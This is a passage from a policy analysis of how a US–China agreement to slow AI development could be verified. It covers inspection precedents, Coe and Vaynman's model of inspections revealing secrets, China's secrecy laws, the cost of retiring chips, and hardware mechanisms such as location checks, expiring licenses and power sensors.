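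China has also agreed to inspections to clear its name. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China let Saudi officials search the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present, and the search found none. The United States declined to apologize, and Chinese commentators have treated the affair as a humiliation. Arrangements with friendlier governments have gone more smoothly. Under a 1997 agreement, China, Russia and three Central Asian neighbors limit their forces near their shared borders and inspect one another's troops.

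The World Health Organization's inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 went much worse. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested that the WHO should have powers like those of weapons inspectors. China took Australia's call for an inquiry as an accusation, and the next month it imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of dumping and subsidies. It admitted a WHO team in January 2021, after a delay over permits. Seventeen foreign and seventeen Chinese experts took part in a four-week study, and the foreign experts spent the first two weeks in quarantine.

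Dominic Dwyer, an Australian on the team, said it had requested raw data on 174 early patients but received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said the foreign experts had seen the data in Wuhan, but that Chinese law prevented them from copying or taking away some of it. China rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. A WHO advisory group reported in 2025 that China had still not provided genetic sequences from many early patients or the information the group wanted about the laboratories' work and safety.

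The dispute between Dwyer and Liang could easily recur in an AI inspection. The 2025 draft treaty forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. This protects secrets, but an inspector who sees a suspicious file can't bring back a copy, and would have only their own account as evidence if the host disputed it.

In the inspections China has accepted, it usually chose the sites or followed the same rules as everyone else. The inspectors were answering a narrow question, and China often had something to gain. It resisted when outsiders wanted raw records from a state laboratory to settle who was to blame for a disaster. Scheduled chip counts at commercial data centers would resemble the access China has granted before, but letting Americans read the internal messages of Chinese AI companies would be new.

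### What else the inspectors would see

A state that is keeping its promise may have good reason to turn inspectors away, even though a rival may take the refusal as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival can also show it how to attack.

Iraq is one of their main cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States went to war in 2003.

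In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects it if it has not yet succeeded. W is what the state gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward for complying, which the state loses if its rival catches it or if its success becomes obvious. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if

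(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λW − k.

If λ is 0.1, W is 100, k is 2 and S is 20, the temptation on the right-hand side is 8, and the level of monitoring τ must be at least one third. But the rival also learns more about the state's weaknesses as τ rises. Suppose that once τ passes one half, the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Any τ between one third and one half then works. If that threshold is one quarter instead, no deal is possible because no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

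Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could keep opening up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The obstacle is therefore what inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check, rather than distrust alone. Coe and Vaynman expect this to be a bigger problem in closed states, because these states have more to conceal and their militaries own more of the relevant sites.

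A data center with both military and civilian customers is close to the worst case for inspections. One such building might run a public chatbot, analyze satellite images for the navy and screen messages for the security services. Inspectors checking its job records for forbidden training would learn which agencies used it and how much computing each one needed. Walking around the site, they would see where the power and cooling came in, which is useful to anyone planning to disable it. The chips' serial numbers could help Washington trace smuggled chips back to the dealers who supplied them.

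The inspected state might also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A Chinese government short of chips could have a similar worry.

The proposals themselves give Beijing reason to worry. AI Frontiers notes that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could sabotage chip suppliers, poison training data or attack the chips with malware. The 2025 draft treaty would gather chips into fewer sites, partly to make them easier to disable. Chinese generals could reasonably fear that inspectors' notes would be used to choose targets.

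Inspectors can agree to limits on what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a short-notice visit. Inspectors lose little by this at a chemical plant, where most of the evidence is in pipes and tanks, but they would lose far more at an AI laboratory, where the computers are the evidence. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one. Human inspectors reading job records have no equivalent way to detect banned work without seeing the details of permitted work.

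China could instead move its military work to separate buildings and keep inspectors out of them. This would protect its secrets, but inspectors could no longer confirm that China was keeping to the cap, because a single exempt data center with 10,000 H100s could exceed that cap within a year.

Neutral inspectors who reported only whether the state was complying could, in principle, avoid the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman caution that both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report a breach and to keep spies out, and the record in Iraq would make that trust difficult. There is also little precedent for neutral inspectors in agreements between two powers. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification arrangements in bilateral agreements and found that 58 relied on the parties' own inspectors.

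### China's secrecy laws

Chinese law would have to permit these inspections. The Law on Guarding State Secrets covers some scientific and technological information. A revision that took effect in May 2024 added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. A July 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law broadened the definition of spying to include obtaining documents and data, beyond state secrets, that relate to national security and interests. An engineer could not easily tell which company records these terms cover.

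Inspectors with access to a whole lab would collect internal documents for a foreign government and ask engineers to explain them. China has detained people for much less sensitive work. In March 2023 the authorities detained five Chinese employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies for its clients, and they released the last of the five in 2025.

These laws need not block an agreement if the leadership wants one. Beijing can authorize the release of secrets to foreigners, and in 2022 it allowed American inspections of the auditors of Chinese companies. A treaty could give inspectors immunity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Employees are harder to protect, because an engineer who tells inspectors about an undeclared cluster could be punished after they leave China. A published exemption that named the records inspectors could read, and protected the people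 who explained them, would therefore be a stronger signal than a general promise to cooperate. Engineers would still have to trust the security services to honor it.

### Do AI secrets leak anyway?

AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would learn little about a company's methods that a rival could not already get. Employees change jobs, publish research and post discoveries on the company chat, while foreign governments can recruit insiders or break into networks. A rival would therefore soon learn the methods of a country that raced ahead.

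Some information about AI laboratories gets out without inspections. DeepSeek and several other Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters and detailed technical reports, so inspectors would already know a good deal about their work. Information also leaks from American companies. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with Chinese companies.

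According to the indictment, though, Ding copied files for about a year and could take only what he had access to. Whole-lab inspectors would have lawful access to nearly everything, every day. The distillation campaigns the White House described also suggest that theft is limited, since a laboratory that already had its rival's best models would have little reason to train on those models' outputs.

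The argument is also mostly about American laboratories. The commentary's most specific example is that Chinese nationals working in them could be bribed or coerced into spying. It contains no evidence that the United States knows as much about what happens inside Chinese laboratories, and a closed state has more ways to stop its employees from talking. If American intelligence already knew that much, the United States would have less need for inspectors.

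A cap on compute would make the remaining secrets more valuable. The 2025 draft treaty cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. If two countries are under the same cap, the one whose methods are a year ahead can get as much from its allowance as the other would from three times the compute. Foreign inspectors could erase that lead by learning its methods, and their government would keep the knowledge even if the agreement collapsed a month later.

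For a company that already publishes its models, the commercial cost of inspection may still be modest. But a foreign government can't learn from leaked training methods which military units use a data center or how to cut its power. The commentary doesn't address those secrets, which matter most in Coe and Vaynman's argument.

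## Shutting down, destroying or moving chips

A state can give up computing capacity without letting foreigners read its companies' messages or learn which military units use a data center. If it shreds its chips or ships them to a warehouse abroad, its rival doesn't need to know what they were running. Inspectors still have to count the chips and watch them being destroyed or shipped, but they learn much less this way than they would by reading the job logs.

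Removing chips also limits post-training and automated AI research, which are hard for inspectors to recognize but need chips just as a large training run does. A new leader who wanted to race would first have to replace the missing chips, giving the rival time to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could enforce AI agreements and treats complete shutdown as the fallback that still works when monitoring leaves doubts.

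These advantages extend only to chips the state has declared, and they last only as long as the removal is hard to undo.

### From a broken seal to a shredder

Switching chips off is the easiest step to reverse. Inspectors seal the circuit breakers, and a meter on the supply line shows whether any power is flowing. Infrared satellite images should also show that the site has gone cold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would require operators to power off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. But a state that changed its mind could break the seals and restart the chips within days. The rival would know at once, though 100,000 restarted chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

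Consolidation means gathering scattered chips into a few monitored sites. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to do this with every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, while foreign inspectors checked the inventories and accompanied the local authorities. Owners could keep using their chips remotely, so consolidation removes no capacity. It does prepare for a shutdown, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. The state would have to move the chips past the inspectors to hide them again, but it could still misuse them on site.

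Gathering the chips could also take longer than 120 days if the remaining sites were too small. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If other large Chinese sites are similarly small, China would need new buildings to consolidate its chips, and building them would look odd during a slowdown.

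A state that stores its chips in a third country cannot get them back by itself. The host can match the serial numbers to the state's register, test a sample and lock up the rest. The commentary to the draft treaty mentions this option, which would work like the escrow that Patell and Guest suggest. Both governments would have to trust the host, since a close ally of the announcing state might quietly return the chips, and an ally of the rival might never return them. Storing Nvidia chips in some countries would probably also require Washington's permission. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil generally need an American license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

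Stored chips also become obsolete. After five years in a warehouse, they would be worth little to the state that deposited them, so the threat of losing them would no longer restrain it much.

A state can reverse the destruction of its chips only by getting new ones. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would supervise the destruction and record it in a certificate, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Large fleets always contain some dead chips, and a state could shred those to exaggerate its sacrifice. A rival assessing voluntary destruction would therefore want to run a test program on a random sample of the chips before they were shredded.

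The drafters estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and their supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs for superintelligence. They still decided to let chips and factories keep operating under supervision, because they think monitoring is feasible and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Moving chips and renting others

Moving chips abroad does not slow AI development if their owner can still use them remotely. A chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Beijing about as well as one in Inner Mongolia can. For the move to have an effect, the host has to disconnect the chips or control what they run.

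Even if the host locks the chips in a warehouse, the state can rent others. Chinese companies began renting in the mid-2020s because American rules kept them from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly forbid using them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts a sharp rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than the country has obtained from any other single source.

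ChinaTalk doubts that this compute is suitable for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites. That reason seems weak, since nearly all the heavy traffic in training passes between chips in the same building, and the engineers can work from anywhere. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that nearly matched the best American ones. A White House official has accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China disputes the allegations and Moonshot has not responded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

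The American rule of November 19 also restricts rentals. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips are going to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s. With that many chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Linked data centers count as one, so a company could not legally split a large run among several small sites. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

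The rule depends on data centers identifying their customers and on the US government knowing about the data centers. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, none would say. The rule also applies to American technology, so it probably wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting Huawei chips in a friendly country.

Still, the compute a closed state rents abroad may be easier to check than its chips at home, because the providers, their invoices and their electricity meters are in countries whose governments the state does not control. A state that sent chips abroad could also promise to cap its companies' foreign rentals, and the host governments could check whether it kept that promise.

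### What other closed states gave up

Libya gave up almost all of its nuclear weapons program. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programs and his longer-range missiles. The next month an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, including centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. A ship took most of the rest in March. The IAEA inventoried the nuclear equipment and spent years reconstructing the program's history.

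Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but had assembled very few. The network was collapsing, so Libya had no easy way to start again. Libya kept a large stock of unenriched uranium and some artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Gaddafi had never declared the shells, and the new authorities revealed them after rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011. NATO aircraft had supported the rebels, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a way to make Libya defenseless before an attack.

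North Korea's best-known concession was much smaller. On June 27, 2008, it blew up the cooling tower of its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in front of foreign television crews. The United States reportedly paid $2.5 million toward the demolition. American technicians had been supervising work to disable the site since the previous November, and IAEA inspectors were monitoring the shutdown. But North Korea still had thousands of spent fuel rods, the plant that could extract plutonium from them, and enough plutonium already extracted for several bombs. It expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a bomb in May. In 2013 it restarted the reactor without rebuilding the tower, cooling the reactor with river water instead.

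Syria surrendered a stockpile of chemical weapons under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the end of October, inspectors from the OPCW and the United Nations had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites and confirmed that Syria had disabled its production equipment. Fighting kept them from visiting the other two, but they checked one by giving Syrian personnel a sealed camera that recorded its position. Foreign ships took away the last of the declared chemicals in June 2014, and the United States and several European countries destroyed them.

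Syria had not declared everything. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its account, and in April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN-OPCW investigation found the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the country might have more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons.

Iran made a large concession that it could reverse. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

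Iran kept the surplus centrifuges in storage on its own territory, under IAEA monitoring. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits and expanding enrichment again. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes to replace those it lost at Arak.

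A rival can judge such concessions by how soon the state could use what it kept to recover what it gave up. North Korea could do without its tower and kept its plutonium. Iran gave up its uranium stockpile but kept the machines and expertise to make another. Libya lost both its equipment and its supplier, which set its nuclear program back much further.

Demolishing a data center is the nearest AI equivalent to blowing up the cooling tower. If the state moved the chips out beforehand, it loses only a building and its power supply. Even a state that does destroy its chips keeps the models it trained on them, and it can run those models on whatever chips remain. The Syrian case also shows that inspectors can oversee the destruction of everything on an incomplete list.

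### What half of China's chips would cost

Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from Epoch AI, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. What they call chips are probably H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk cites an Epoch total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the ownership data run to the end of 2025 and include Huawei but not China's smaller chip designers.

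The figure also seems to omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk made its own count of each source:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
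| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Excluding the rented compute, the total is about 1.8 million. A government that declared only 1.12 million might be leaving out more than a third of the chips in the country.

Suppose China retires half of the smaller figure, or 560,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each, so buying that much capacity new would cost $17.5 billion. In 2025 Amazon cut the lifetime it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, which means they lose 20 percent of their original price each year. At that rate, if the retired chips were two years old on average, they would be worth 60 percent of the new price, or $10.5 billion. With a three-year lifetime, they would be worth $5.8 billion.

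These figures are rough. Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance, so an H100-equivalent of them may do less useful work than an H100. But scarcity could push prices in China above the American level.

Retiring the chips would also interrupt the services that run on them. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and customers use it 55 percent of the time, 560,000 of them earn $5.4 billion a year. The $10.5 billion already includes this income, because the price of a used chip reflects its future rent. But customers usually gain more from computing than they pay for it. If the services are worth twice the rent, customers would lose another $5.4 billion a year until replacements arrived, bringing the first year's cost to about $16 billion.

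The loss could be smaller if the remaining chips had spare capacity. In a companion article that estimates China's compute from the demand for it, ChinaTalk assumes that the country uses only 20 percent of its whole fleet's capacity at a given time, partly because many chips are in reserve, in transit or not yet online. At that rate, the other half of the fleet might absorb much of the displaced work.

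Even $16 billion is less than a tenth of 1 percent of China's annual output. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power could easily afford it. The rival would learn more from what the remaining chips could do than from the cost.

### The chips that remain

With 560,000 H100-equivalents left, China could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days if it used them all for one run. For such a run to take at least a year, China could keep only about 8,000, which means giving up more than 99 percent of the declared stock and nearly all the AI services that run on it. Removing chips can therefore slow a state down, but unless the state is willing to do almost without AI, enforcing a cap this low also requires someone to monitor the remaining chips.

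Which chips China retires also matters. It bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The H20's arithmetic is slow, so together they equal only about 224,000 H100s, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. China could retire its H20s and give up a fifth of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents while losing little of its capacity to train new models. Chatbots and other services that depend on H20s would be affected more than the H100-equivalent figure suggests.

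A laboratory director ordered to give up half the country's chips might start with those outside the main training cluster. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumes a dedicated training cluster of only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, so China could retire half its stock without removing any chips from that cluster. The rival would therefore want the agreement to name the chips by type and serial number. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly listed the warships each country had to scrap.

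### How soon new chips could replace them

Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents after production of its current chips began in early 2024, according to ChinaTalk. If that took two years, Huawei alone could replace the 560,000 retired chips in about 19 months at the same pace of 350,000 a year, and sooner if it expanded production. A shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need could slow production.

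Imports could shorten the wait. The US now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under license, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported earlier in 2026 that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so if all of those arrived, Huawei could make up the rest in less than eleven months. If smuggling also continued at its 2025 rate, which ChinaTalk puts at 312,000 H100-equivalents a year, the wait would fall to under six months.

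Most of these chips would probably have reached China anyway. The retirement would still leave China with 560,000 fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, but that gap would matter less each year as the fleet grew. A rival that slowed down in return for a one-time retirement could find a year later that China had as much compute as before.

The United States could delay the recovery by withholding H200 licenses. IFP also found that chip manufacturers could not meet demand in 2026, with some customers offering twice the usual price, so China might struggle to buy replacements elsewhere. Neither obstacle would stop Huawei from making chips, so China would also have to limit its own production for the loss to last. The draft treaty would allow annual caps on new AI chips and halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. China would then have to admit foreign inspectors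 to the factories it is building to escape American export controls.

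## Accepting monitoring devices on or inside the chips

A state could still break its cap with the chips it keeps, so its rival will want to know what they are running. Inspectors could find out from job records, but they would also learn other secrets. A device might check for banned work without exposing the permitted work. Engineers could build monitoring features into AI chips or attach separate devices to them, and the two governments could agree that the hardware reports only whether a site is obeying the limit.

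Monitoring devices would also check the chips continuously, so a company could not hide a forbidden training run by pausing it for a week. The chips could keep serving customers, which they could not do if the state had shredded them or locked them in a warehouse abroad.

A device that caught as many violations as an inspector but revealed less would make possible some agreements that Coe and Vaynman's model rules out. This is the best argument for monitoring devices, but both governments would have to trust them.

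*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organization RAND, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. One layer uses features inside the chips, another uses attached network taps, and a third uses attached sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build all six, but as of July 2025 many of the technologies either did not exist or had not been tested against a determined opponent.

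### Signed reports from the chip

The on-chip layer starts with secure boot. At startup, the chip runs system software only if it carries a valid digital signature from an approved party, usually the manufacturer. That software can then keep a record of what the chip does.

The record can identify the work without containing it. Software can compute a file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. At the end of a training run, the chip could produce a certificate with the fingerprints of the code, the data and the finished model, and sign it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The rival would check the signature with the matching public key and compare the fingerprints with those of the run the state declared. Baker and colleagues also outline a design in which the operator could not delete a certificate or prevent the chip from making one.

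Sometimes the rival would need to test a model, for instance to see whether the model has a forbidden skill. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, would let the rival run the test without getting a copy of the model. The state supplies the model and the rival supplies the test questions, both encrypted, and the chip makes them available only to a program that both sides have read. The chip then signs the result, which could be a single pass or fail.

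Nvidia, Google, Graphcore and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Open-source software also exists for a limited kind of workload certificate, but the comprehensive version is still only a design. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way for the software to identify every model and dataset on a chip.

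### Location checks and expiring licenses

Location checks rely on the speed of light, which in optical fiber is about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to a chip. The chip answers with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away.

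Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the chip were actually in Beijing, nearly 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, its answer would take about 45 milliseconds even on a perfect connection. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers.

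During a slowdown, location checks could show between inspections that declared chips were still roughly where the state said. They would not show what the chips were running, and chips outside the system would not respond. Locating chips in China precisely would also require landmarks in or near the country, and the rival would need some way to protect any on Chinese soil.

Licenses that expire would let the rival stop chips as well as watch them. A chip would leave the factory with a counter and the licensing body's public key. Each license would be a signed file that allowed a certain amount of work, perhaps a week's worth. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and slow down or stop if the operator didn't load a new license in time. This is called offline licensing, because the operator can deliver the file by hand and the chip never needs an internet connection.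 Intel used licenses in some server processors it launched in 2023 to activate features that customers paid for.

The licenses have to expire quickly. With monthly licenses, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations before the rival could refuse a renewal. With weekly licenses, it could finish at most a quarter of the run by then.

Licensing would also work on chips the rival couldn't find, because a hidden cluster would stop once its licenses ran out. But it has no effect on chips made without the feature. Baker and colleagues point out that someone would first have to find the factories that make new chips, and perhaps the older clusters.

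In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for AI training that would include offline licensing and limits on total operations built into the hardware. They also suggest that large clusters could be shut down remotely or automatically if they exceeded a threshold. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

A closed state would be reluctant to give its rival such a button, and Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement. The state would license its own chips, but only from a small set of machines whose communications the rival could monitor. The rival would see every renewal and could spot a license for a chip that wasn't on the state's list, but it couldn't turn off the country's data centers in a crisis by refusing renewals.

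### Devices outside the chip

Network taps rely on the large amounts of data that chips have to exchange when they train a model together. After each training step, the chips share updates to the model's parameters, and one full set can be as large as the model itself, or about two terabytes for a trillion parameters. A million tokens of text, by contrast, fit in a few megabytes. The traffic between distant parts of a data center therefore looks very different when the chips are training a large model than when they are answering customers' questions.

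A tap would log a random sample of the traffic between chips, servers or racks, and a separate trusted computer would compare it with what the declared job should produce. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but the components that carry this traffic are proprietary, and some share a package with the AI chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but reveal less. Taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the state shares the key.

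Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the traffic than in reading it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for training updates. A group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations by itself. The rival would have to inspect and monitor the equipment but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

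Such limits work better for capping large training runs than for enforcing other kinds of slowdown. A group of 128 chips could still run many of the small experiments involved in automated AI research, or generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so the governments might have to tighten the limits over time.

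Power sensors are simpler and don't read the code or data. If the declared jobs should occupy a site's 10,000 H100s for only half the month, but the meter shows the chips drawing nearly their full 14 megawatts throughout, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy. Sensors for temperature and electromagnetic signals could add detail. Comparing the readings with declared workloads is part of compute accounting.

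Sensors can show how heavily chips are being used more reliably than they can show what the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could make it difficult to classify workloads from power use alone, though temporary access to the code would help inspectors. Measurement error could also hide a training run. If readings at a site with 100,000 H100s were accurate to within 5 percent, they could miss the use of 5,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months.

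James Petrie and colleagues have proposed combining several of these functions in a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A second processor beside the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A secure enclosure protects both processors and, in some versions, destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

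### What is ready

That time has passed, and the field still seems a long way from a complete system. In a 2026 report, IFP urged the US government and industry to prototype verification technology, set up hardware testbeds, fund prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data center. Most of these steps would be unnecessary if suitable equipment were already available.

| Mechanism | What the rival would learn | Stage in late 2026 | Could it cover chips already installed? |
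|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload reports | Which code, data and model a job used | A limited version exists, but the comprehensive one is a design | Only chips with suitable security features |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated on H100s, and similar commercial software is in use | Yes, if they can prove their identity |
| Expiring licenses | Which chips are asking to keep working | Designed for AI chips, with commercial precedents in other processors | Mostly not |
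| Network taps | What kind of data chips exchange | The most revealing versions are designs | Partly |
| Power sensors | How hard chips are working | Meters are common, but the analysis needs more research | Yes |
| Secure enclosures | Whatever the agreed program reports | Designed, with no complete system in service | Yes, in the version meant for retrofitting |

A state that holds the monitoring hardware may be able to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough. They consider separate devices easier to secure because engineers can design them purely for security, without sacrificing it for speed.

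### China's dispute over the H20

Beijing has already accused a foreign chipmaker of hiding controls in its products. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Washington had blocked sales of the chip to China in April and had just agreed to let them resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

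Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer published a statement opposing kill switches in principle, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had a commercial motive to make the accusation because it wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. But the suspicion had some basis in American policy. That May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill would require covered chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days. The Commerce Department would then study further measures, including ways to verify workloads, and could later require them. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities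 had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips.

### American tracking tools and legislation

The bill became less strict in the House. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. This version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

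In July, a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026) said the Senate's annual defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips for China. Beijing has repeatedly denounced all three as attempts to weaponize trade and technology, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the three measures for the final defense bill in early December. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

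The American semiconductor industry's main association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks would make chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says location checks based on signal delay protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips.

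Nvidia has developed its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. When Nvidia introduced it in 2025, the company said that the service was optional and that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer this first on its newer Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The version Nvidia released for general use in May 2026 also lists a customer's chips, monitors their health and checks their integrity.

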